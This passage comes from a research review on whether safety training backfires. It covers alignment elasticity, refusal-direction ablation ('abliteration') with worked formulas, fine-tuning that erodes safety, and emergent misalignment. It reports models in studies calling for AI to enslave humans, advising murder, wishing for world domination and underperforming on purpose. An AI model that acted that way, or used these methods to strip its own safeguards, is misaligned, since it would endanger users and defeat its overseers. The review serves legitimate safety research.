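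The simplest case is a model that answers with a single token. Supervised fine-tuning makes a token more likely if it is more common in the training data than in the model's own output, and less likely if it is less common. Write p₊ for the chance of an aligned answer and p₋ for the chance of a non-aligned one, so that p₊ + p₋ = 1. If training on one token has no side effects on similar tokens, a small training step changes the score by

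ΔS = η · p₊p₋ · (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) dᵢ

rebound force = −p₊P₊ + p₋P₋

Here η is the learning rate and dᵢ is the share of token i in the training data. Token i has probability aᵢ in the model's aligned answers and bᵢ in its non-aligned ones. The driving force is the effect of the new data, which is positive when the data look more like the model's aligned answers and negative when they look more like its non-aligned ones.

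The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. P₊, the sum of the squared aᵢ, measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. A model that always refuses in the same words has P₊ = 1. With two equally likely aligned answers, P₊ is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.1. P₋ is the same measure for non-aligned answers. The full theory adds up these effects over every token of an answer and accounts for how training on one answer affects similar ones.

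Suppose a model has two equally likely ways of refusing and ten equally likely ways of giving harmful help, so P₊ is 0.5 and P₋ is 0.1. The rebound force vanishes when p₊P₊ equals p₋P₋, which gives

p₊ = P₋ / (P₊ + P₋) = 0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17

| Chance of an aligned answer, p₊ | Rebound force | Rebound force × p₊p₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.47 | −0.022 |
| 0.70 | −0.32 | −0.067 |
| 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.034 |
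| 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | +0.07 | +0.003 |

The rebound force pushes the alignment score toward 0.17 from either side. The force is strongest in the most aligned model, but in this example the score changes fastest at around 0.7, because the factor p₊p₋ is small when nearly every answer is aligned.

The balance point, 0.17, is the fraction of the model's distinct answers that are aligned (two of twelve). Acting alone, the rebound force spreads probability evenly over the available answers, and there are more ways to comply with a harmful request than to refuse it.

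On this reference's own reading, the balance point can differ from the base model's level, because the simplified formula doesn't refer to the base model. If the base model gave aligned answers 40% of the time, a pull toward 17% would lead to overshoot, but if it gave them 10% of the time, the pull would fade before the model returned to that level. Alignment training could also move the balance point. A base model might have ten ways of avoiding harm, such as changing the subject or misunderstanding the request, and ten ways of giving harmful help, which would put its balance point at 50%. Training that narrowed the ten harmless replies to two stock refusals would lower it to 17%.

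This could cause overshoot, but it has not been tested, and the same equations give reasons for caution. P₊ and P₋ change as the model trains, so the balance point moves. The rebound force also acts only when there is training data, and if the data matched the model's current output exactly, the driving force would cancel it. With enough training, the data determine where the model ends up. A large amount of unsafe data would push an aligned model past the base model's level, but it would do the same to a never-aligned model.

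### Fast return and faster re-alignment

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Each model first had some general instruction training, which brings the baseline closer to a helpful-only model. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version had already had some safety training.

The other two models were trained to give safe answers and then trained on unsafe ones. Their safety rates quickly returned to the baseline, however long the safety training had lasted. Likewise, models that had learned broad misbehaviour from bad advice lost most of it within a few steps of training on good advice. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar result with GPT-4.1, where retraining lowered one misaligned model's harmfulness score to 0.18,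 close to the original models' average of 0.07.

These results again support reversion. Huang and colleagues' rule for choosing saved models for later tests covers runs that pass the baseline. But they don't measure how far past it a model can go, or give the same unsafe data to a model without safety training.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether narrower training leads to a stronger rebound. They used four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to replies in ten different styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. This held for further fine-tuning on unsafe data and on ordinary instruction data, though the latter should exert little driving force of its own. The forces in the theory involve quantities too large to calculate in a real language model, so the experiments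 don't measure them directly. Huang and colleagues present the results only as evidence consistent with the theory.

Returning models' scores to the baseline did not erase the earlier training. In a three-stage experiment, models trained on one kind of data, then on its opposite until their scores returned to baseline, and then on the first kind again. The longer the first stage, the faster the models learned in the third. Huang and colleagues call this the *rehearsal priming effect*.

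To look for the trace the first stage had left, they measured how well the models still predicted that stage's data. The table gives the average log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged here over the three runs. Values closer to zero mean better prediction. Every model in the table scored about the same as the baseline on behaviour.

| First-stage data | No first stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
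|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.11 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
| Positive film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −2.86 |
| Bad advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.19 | −2.10 | −2.14 |

For the safe answers, the change from −1.38 to −1.04 means the typical next-token probability rose from about 25% to 35%. Most of the trace was there after only 128 steps. The bad-advice results are noisier, but they also stay above the value for a model trained without the first stage.

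Elasticity alone doesn't explain this trace of safety training, because a model that had returned to its pre-trained distribution would predict the safe answers no better than it did before that training. A model's harm rate can therefore return to its starting level while the model remains different internally. This difference is useful after safety training, because a formerly aligned model is easier to make safe again than one that was never aligned. After emergent misalignment it is a risk, because a repaired model may pass every behavioural test and still need only a few steps of bad training to misbehave again.

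### When harmless data erode safety

In both theories, the contents of the new data matter less than how training on them changes the model. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to data with no harmful content. An aligned model sometimes refuses harmless requests, and training it to answer them teaches it to replace refusals with answers. Harmful fine-tuning teaches the same thing on harmful requests. If the model learns to do this in general, it may start answering harmful requests that were not in its training data.

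They fine-tuned three aligned models and scored their answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help.

| Aligned model | Ordinary harmless data | Harmless data that train the model to stop refusing | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

An automatic filter found nothing harmful in the data behind the middle column. Training on it still damaged the model, but much less than openly harmful data did. The damage also depended on what the model learned. When the model could treat the new examples as a narrow exception, it mostly kept refusing harmful requests.

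The best evidence for the proposed cause comes from a test that kept the training answers fixed and varied how often the model had refused the requests beforehand. When it had refused 6% of them, the harm score after training was 1.07, close to the untouched model's 1.01. When it had refused 88%, the score was 2.03. The scores at the two refusal rates in between also rose in order, although each of the four rates had only one training run. Wang, Hu and colleagues also compared the changes in the weights with those caused by harmful data. They found somewhat more similarity than for ordinary data, but the difference was clear only in a small set of weights chosen because they differed most from ordinary training.

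This account fits an earlier result from Fraser and colleagues, who found that training a Llama model on its own answers raised its harmfulness far less than training it on human-written ones. The model's own answers don't require it to replace a refusal with something else. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) connects the same idea to elasticity, arguing that reversion comes mainly from examples where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the training target, because these change the weights most.

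Training on the harmless requests should barely change a model that never refused, because it already answers them, while the aligned model's harm rate could rise a good deal. This comparison is an inference, since Wang, Hu and colleagues tested only aligned models, and it would be less clear-cut for a base model that refuses some requests. Even if the aligned model's harm rate rose much more, that would not be matched overshoot. Once the aligned model's refusals are gone, this mechanism gives no reason for its harm rate to exceed that of a model that never refused.

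## Is a model with its refusals removed worse than one that never learned to refuse?

Directly removing a model's refusals, unlike fine-tuning, gives it no new examples to learn from. If the resulting model were more harmful than one that never learned to refuse, the likely cause would be the alignment training or the method used to remove the refusals. Researchers have removed refusals from many models, but they have nearly always compared the result with the aligned original rather than with a model that never learned to refuse.

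### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing averages. Let μ be a model's average activations on harmful requests at some layer, and ν its average on harmless ones. The difference

r = μ − ν

points from harmless toward harmful. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction but a length of 1. Removing the direction from activations x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

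x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂

The term in brackets is the projection of x onto the direction. After the change, the projection is zero and the part of x at right angles to the direction is unchanged. People can also make the same change permanent by editing the weights, and they share the resulting models under the name "abliterated".

Suppose, for example, that activations contain only two numbers, averaging (4, 7) on harmful requests and (1, 3) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average has a projection of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, and the harmless average has a projection of 3. Removing the direction subtracts (4.8, 6.4) from the harmful average and (1.8, 2.4) from the harmless one, so both averages become (−0.8, 0.6).

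| Change to the activations | Projection, harmful requests | Projection, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the whole difference r | 3 | −2 |

Suppose this model refuses whenever the projection is above 5. It originally refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and removing the direction makes it answer both. A never-aligned model from the same base might have a projection of 4 on harmful requests, because it represents the harm without refusing, and it also answers both. This is reversion, because the two models behave the same even though their activations differ.

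The ablated model would overshoot only if it did something worse than answer harmful requests, such as volunteering harmful suggestions. If large negative projections onto the refusal direction had that effect, a projection of −8 could cause overshoot, but removal sets the projection to 0. The argument for reversion covers removing the direction, not reversing it.

The argument has a gap when the never-aligned model is a base model. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models already refuse some harmful requests, so their projections must sometimes cross the threshold. Ablating the direction in the aligned model can remove these older refusals along with the new ones. The ablated model would then have a higher harm rate than the base model even if alignment training did no damage, and removing the direction from both models should eliminate the difference.

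### What happened in real models

The table gives Arditi and colleagues' results for Llama-3 8B Instruct. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, here the original model's own answers to harmless instructions, so a higher loss means the change has disturbed ordinary behaviour.

| Version | Answers containing a refusal phrase | Answers judged unsafe | Loss on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
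| Original | 95% | 3% | 0.195 |
| Direction removed | 1% | 85% | 0.213 |
| Difference subtracted | 1% | 84% | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 0% | 92% | 0.273 |

Subtracting the difference disturbs harmless answers far more than removing the direction does. This fits the example, where subtraction pushes harmless requests to −2, outside their usual range, but it is weak evidence about overshoot because higher loss shows only that the text has become less like the original model's.

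Fine-tuning produced slightly more unsafe answers than ablation, but a seven-point gap could easily be chance with 100 requests, the size of the paper's main test. Both altered models also started from the aligned one, so neither can stand in for a model that never learned to refuse.

Removing refusals doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. When asked for a bomb tutorial, an ablated Gemma 7B described mixing baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are ingredients for a bath bomb. The answer contained no refusal phrase, and the judge correctly rated it safe.

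Written instructions can also restore much of the lost refusal behavior. Llama-2's default system prompt, which is placed before the user's message, tells the model to avoid harmful content. The ablated 7B model gave harmful answers to 80% of HarmBench requests without this prompt and 23% with it. For the ablated 70B model, the rate fell from 63% to 4%. The same prompt made little difference to ablated Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 76% of requests with it and 79% with Qwen's own system prompt. At least in Llama-2, then, the ability to decline harmful requests does not depend entirely on the direction that Arditi and colleagues removed.

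### What later work has revised

Later work still finds that a simple change can suppress most refusals, but it suggests that more than one direction is involved. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. *Minionese* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some attacks suppressed refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful. A model without refusals may therefore still be able to recognise harm.

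*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested directions taken from eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, crime and requests too vague to answer. On a common pool of requests that the models had refused, removing one category's direction often had little effect. In Gemma 2 9B, no single direction turned more than 14% of the refusals into answers. Single directions turned 14% to 39% into answers in Llama 3 8B, and 1% to 74% in Qwen 7B. A direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven categories turned 81% into answers in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Ablated models can therefore keep very different amounts of refusal, and one that keeps a lot may look like evidence against overshoot only because the removal was incomplete. Incomplete removal may be more common in newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that direction-based removal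 left more refusals in newer Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models than in their predecessors, but not in Mistral Small.

In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out that a projection of zero need not mean "no refusal", because a model's ordinary activations can lie far from zero. They instead set the projection to its average on harmless requests. In the two-dimensional example, that would put both kinds of request at 3 instead of 0.

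This matters for the prediction of reversion because removing the direction sets the projection to zero. If the neutral level is 3, that overshoots it by 3, even though the projection never becomes negative. Marshall and colleagues saw a severe case in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that produced nonsense when they set the projection to zero and coherent text when they set it to its average on harmless prompts. The chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested stayed coherent, so zero was probably close enough to their neutral level. Missing the neutral level also seems more likely to make a model incoherent than malicious, and incoherent text is of little use to someone trying to cause harm.

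### Side effects of removal

Ablation also changes behaviour beyond refusal. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, while scores on most other tests hardly changed. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B Instruct rejected the premise, whereas the ablated version suggested reasons for keeping such a secret. Questioning a false premise is similar to refusing, so the two behaviours may share some internal mechanisms.

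A stronger test uses a task that models never refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their ablated versions predict whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over the next week, giving them all the same evidence and collecting 21,600 predictions. The ablated Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen3 7.4 points more often. None of the models predicted better than a coin flip, so the extra optimism did not reflect skill. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen, which is evidence against a general loosening of inhibitions.

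These results show that ablation changes more than refusals. They don't show whether it moves the model toward or away from its never-aligned state, because Fafuła compared each ablated model only with its aligned original, as Arditi and colleagues did with TruthfulQA. If a helpful-only Gemma 4 were just as optimistic as the ablated one, the shift would be a return to the never-aligned state on a trait that nobody meant to change.

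### What helpful-only models are like

Helpful-only models are the natural baseline, but *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, found that many of them also have problems. It tested four helpful-only models and one ablated model.

| Model | Main problems |
|---|---|
| Jinx 32B, made from Qwen3-32B | Often severe misalignment; regret after harmful answers; support for users' delusions |
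| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional misalignment, usually a wish for fewer restrictions; support for delusions |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Frequent refusals of harmful requests; regret after harmful answers |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | Some refusals; support for delusions; more deliberate underperformance than the ordinary version when success would conflict with an assigned goal |
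| Ablated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Some misalignment; support for delusions |

Jinx's misalignment went well beyond complying with harmful requests. In response to a standard set of eight harmless questions, it suggested crimes and expressed a wish for world domination. Yet after giving a harmful answer, it often described the answer as inappropriate. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts, so they had not become neutral tools that follow any instruction.

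The ablated Qwen model shows how removing refusals can expose another trained-in behaviour. With step-by-step reasoning turned on in both models, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and gave pro-party answers to 72.5%, while the ablated version refused none and gave pro-party answers to 96.5%. Slanted answers seem to have replaced most of the refusals.

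If a never-aligned Qwen gave fewer slanted answers than the ablated one, this would be an unusual case of overshoot, because the extra bias would come from training that survived the ablation rather than from damage to a safeguard. But the study gives no rate for a never-aligned version, and the slant could also come from the pre-training data.

### Why the training recipe matters

The researchers then made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models by training them to comply with harmful requests, mixing in maths problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same problems appeared, including regret, support for delusions and some misalignment, which generally grew as training went on. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment.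 The problems therefore seem to come from the compliance examples rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Two additions to the training reduced most of the problems. Both used a written constitution that describes a consistent helpful-only character:

- The first added questions about that character to the supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning.
- The second also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

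The resulting models still complied with harmful requests, but they showed less misalignment, regret and censorship, and they were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. To check whether the training had only hidden misalignment, the researchers first asked the models harmful questions. This slightly increased power-seeking answers from the models trained on documents, but the level stayed well below that of other helpful-only models.

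Even with the remedies, the new models still often supported delusions, and they showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first. Those trained on synthetic documents underperformed on purpose more often than either ordinary or other helpful-only models. They could also be cold. When a user mentioned a bereavement before asking about something else, a document-trained Haiku answered the question and ignored the loss, whereas the original Haiku expressed sympathy.

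A baseline's harm rate therefore depends on how its developers made it. Jinx is already so misaligned that using it for N₀ could hide an overshoot in malice. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refuses, so using it could create an overshoot in harmful compliance. Many of these baselines also aren't strictly never-aligned. In their main experiments, the researchers started with models that already had alignment training, then trained them to stop refusing.

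A helpful-only model can also change a lot under a harmless perturbation. Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning their helpful-only GPT-4o on benign human-written data, or on examples of gaming a task's scoring, raised its misalignment to up to three times the original 7%. They don't know whether other models behave this way, but with a rise of that size, an apparent overshoot could disappear once the helpful-only model is given the same perturbation as the aligned one.

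The helpful-only study also trained some base models directly, which is a clearer test of a never-aligned starting point. Training on harmless maths conversations taught these models to follow instructions on other subjects, but some then often refused harmful requests, so leaving refusals out of the instruction data is evidently not enough to prevent them.

Training base models to comply with harmful requests often produced more emergent misalignment than giving similar training to already aligned models, which is the opposite of matched overshoot. The finding concerns malice after fine-tuning, so it doesn't establish how ablation affects harmful compliance. But it is evidence against the general idea that alignment training leaves a model more dangerous once its refusals are gone.

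### Removing refusals after safety pretraining

Safety that comes from pre-training data might be harder to remove than refusals added later. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM2 with different pre-training data. The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing a refusal direction, and GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

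| Pre-training data | Effect of removal on refusals of harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Raw data, with no safety measures | Refusals fell |
| Only text that classifiers rated safe | Refusals fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Most refusals of any version beforehand, but many lost |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful content | Refusals stayed high, with only a small change |
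| Safe and rewritten text, plus dialogues containing refusals | Smaller loss than without the dialogues |
| All of these measures together | Most prompts still refused, with the smallest change |

The raw-data model is the closest thing here to a never-aligned model, and it went through the same ablation as the others, so this is one of the few experiments with a version of all four measurements. After the ablation, the model with every safety measure still refused most harmful prompts, while the raw-data model had lost refusals. There was no sign of matched overshoot on this test.

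The experiment measured refusal, not harmful compliance. It used 50 harmful prompts and had no error bars, so small differences mean little. The paper also concludes that training on refusals alone is easy to undo, but its pre-training comparison didn't test this directly, since none of these versions had refusal dialogues as its only safety measure.

A more serious concern is that the ablation may have targeted the wrong direction. Agnihotri and colleagues write that they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, then took the main axis of variation in what remained. The subtraction removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is what Arditi and colleagues used to define the refusal direction. If the description is accurate, some versions may have kept their refusals because the ablation removed something else. Qwen3-14B lost no refusals in Agnihotri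 and colleagues' test, whereas Fafuła's ablated Qwen3-30B had lost nearly all of its refusals in a brief check with six sensitive prompts.

### The missing comparison

A search found no study that directly addresses this question by comparing an ablated aligned model with a helpful-only model trained from the same base. The closest comparison is in the helpful-only study, which includes an ablated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and a version of the same model trained to stop refusing. Both started as the aligned model, so the comparison is between two ways of removing refusals.

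A commenter on the study's post describes a week of informal experiments with ablation and with training for compliance. Ablation mostly preserved the original model's tendencies but left some refusals. Training for compliance removed refusals more completely but caused some misalignment, especially when the example answers were enthusiastic or openly obedient. Plain, neutral answers caused much less misalignment. If these results hold up, an ablated model could be less malicious than a carelessly trained helpful-only one, but also less willing to comply.

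A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, with refusal examples for only one, and then remove the refusal direction from both. If removal only undoes what the refusal examples taught, the two copies should then behave alike. If the copy trained on refusals is more harmful but its answers are no more skilful, that would be evidence of matched overshoot.

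## Does emergent misalignment hit safety-trained models harder?

Researchers have given the same bad training data to safety-trained, helpful-only and base models. Emergent misalignment is therefore one of the few areas with direct evidence on whether safety-trained models end up worse than the others after the same perturbation. The harm here is malice rather than compliance with harmful requests.

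### Insecure code and its controls

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends an experiment the team first published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

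The researchers then asked both models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o was also used to score every answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. One advised a person who was tired of their husband to have him killed.

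Three control experiments changed one thing each:

- *Secure code.* The training was very similar, but the assistant's code had no flaws. This tests whether fine-tuning on code is enough.
- *Compliance with harmful requests.* The examples taught the model not to refuse. This tests whether the malice is a by-product of lost refusals.
- *Insecure code on request.* The code was the same, but the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. This tests whether the flawed code itself is responsible.

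None of these produced similar misbehaviour. The last control is the most informative because it kept the assistant's code from the main experiment and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. Giving a user flawed code without warning suggests ill will, unless the user asked for it for a class.

Training data without any code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations contained many numbers such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction, and it became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the form of Python code.

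The 20% figure also depends on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing which ones brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with the eight questions, the effect was smaller but still present, with 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a model trained on secure code.

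### Why lost refusals don't explain it

In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, fine-tuning GPT-4o barely changed how often it refused harmful requests, but it changed other scores a lot. If fine-tuning had simply worn away the model's safety training, refusals should have dropped. Higher scores are better on every row.

| Test | Original GPT-4o | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
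| Harmful requests refused | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Alignment of completed sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |

The second row comes from completions of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

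The control model trained to comply with harmful requests showed the reverse pattern, answering those requests without becoming broadly malicious. Since each change can occur without the other, emergent misalignment can't just be a side effect of lost refusals.

Showing overshoot also requires a comparison with a model that was never aligned. The original GPT-4o and the control that complies with harmful requests both started out aligned, so the helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues tested is a better baseline. Emergent misalignment is overshoot by this comparison, because the helpful-only model's 7% misalignment score came from a few narrow areas, whereas training GPT-4o on bad advice produced misaligned answers across many kinds of question.

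The comparison with base models is less clear. Giordani found that a base model and an insecure-code model gave similar probabilities to a malicious reply, which suggests that fine-tuning returned the model to its base behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned aligned Qwen models on narrow datasets, then compared the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned models and their base models on each question. If fine-tuning only restored the base model's behavior, the scores should be similar.

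On 320 questions about harm, all seven tuned models tested scored significantly differently from their base models. On 1,414 everyday questions, three of five did. The correlation between tuned and base scores averaged about 0.3 on both sets, so the base model's score on a question explains only about 9% of the variation in the tuned model's. This is evidence against a simple return to the base model, but it doesn't establish overshoot, because a tuned model can differ from its base by being more or less harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest an instruction-tuned model without safety training as a cleaner comparison.

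### The same bad data without safety training

To test for matched overshoot, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its instruction-tuned version on the same code. The base model then answered everything with code, so the usual questions didn't work. Instead, they put each question inside a small web application built with Flask, a Python toolkit, and the model answered by completing the program.

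They also had to distinguish malicious answers from those that just contained insecure code. For example, a model might list kind things to do as ruler of the world but include a command that deletes every file on a computer. To exclude such answers, they raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 out of 100 and confirmed by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than bad code.

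The base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while those trained on secure code did not. So emergent misalignment can arise without alignment training. The base models were also more misaligned than the instruction-tuned models trained on the same data, which is the opposite of matched overshoot.

That second finding is tentative. The Flask format made the instruction-tuned models more misaligned, and it may affect the two kinds of model differently. Malice and insecure code are also hard to tell apart, because an answer can be both, like one that made a web page display the message "join my cult". Betley and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates and say the difference needs testing in other models and settings.

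Wang and colleagues avoided the format problem by using a helpful-only GPT-4o, which can answer ordinary questions. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, maths and car maintenance. Every question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning the safety-trained GPT-4o on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every area, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

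The helpful-only model became about as misaligned as the safety-trained model when trained on the same wrong answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training did not meaningfully increase or decrease the effect. This is the best available test of matched overshoot, because both models had learned to answer questions and received the same data. However, it covers only one model family, and the helpful-only model had extra training to answer every query, so the two models differed in more than whether they refused requests.

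Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and a helpful-only version of it. The models wrote their own answers, and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. To avoid counting incoherent answers as misaligned, the researchers compared the latest saved version of each model that still gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. Both kinds of model became misaligned, but the helpful-only ones became substantially more so.

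Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains models to imitate the same supplied answers, whatever they would have written themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from answers it produces, so if safety training makes malicious answers rare, there are fewer of them to reward.

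These results fit the finding in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* that base models trained to comply with harmful requests often became more misaligned than aligned models given similar training. Safety-trained models did not fare worse in any of the three comparisons.

### Characters learned in pre-training

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

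x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one token, b is a fixed starting point, and each d is a direction, called a *feature*. The number f in front of each d measures how active that feature is. Most of these numbers are zero for any one token, which makes it easier to work out what each feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

The autoencoder had learned 2.1 million features from pre-training text. The researchers measured how much more active each one was after GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. An increase alone doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so they steered the model toward and away from each one. They limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

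The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

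The written reasoning of the misaligned o3-mini models is also evidence for this. The original model often wrote that it was answering as ChatGPT, while models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy".

These findings suggest why the effects of narrow training spread. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. Someone who would knowingly give dangerous advice about car brakes would probably behave badly in other ways too. Training on bad car advice makes that kind of character more prominent because this helps the model predict the advice, and the character's other habits come with it. This explanation also fits the control in which the user asked for insecure code. An ordinary helpful assistant might provide it, so the model can match the data without taking on a worse character.

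On this account, the model learns malicious characters in pre-training, not in safety training. But Wang and colleagues steered the finished GPT-4o, not its base model, so their experiment leaves open whether alignment training makes the toxic persona easier to bring out.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has a similar gap. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the study identified a small group of directions linked to personas. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, the directions came from an aligned model, so they may or may not predate its alignment training. Blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show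 whether blocking would stop that behaviour from spreading once learned.

Other researchers explain the spread of misalignment differently. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work which found that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaving in one area only, and fits the training data better. It also cites a study by Vetter and colleagues that traced persona features to particular pre-training documents. Text written by AI models, or laid out as instructions and responses, seemed important in carrying those features over into misbehaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model shifts toward worse characters and also partly loses its ability to keep characters apart.

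A single "evil" character is too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues consider the reason for the spread an open question. None of these explanations requires safety training. The Waluigi hypothesis does, because it holds that teaching a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out.

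Emergent misalignment is easy to suppress, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that harmless fine-tuning can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original bad data.

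### More alignment before the bad data

If characters from pre-training cause the problem, better characters in the pre-training data might prevent it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and different material about AI in its training data. The researchers then described thousands of high-stakes situations and asked each model to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one.

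| Text about AI in the pre-training data | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus invented accounts of misaligned AI | 51% |
| Ordinary text plus invented accounts of well-behaved AI | 9% |

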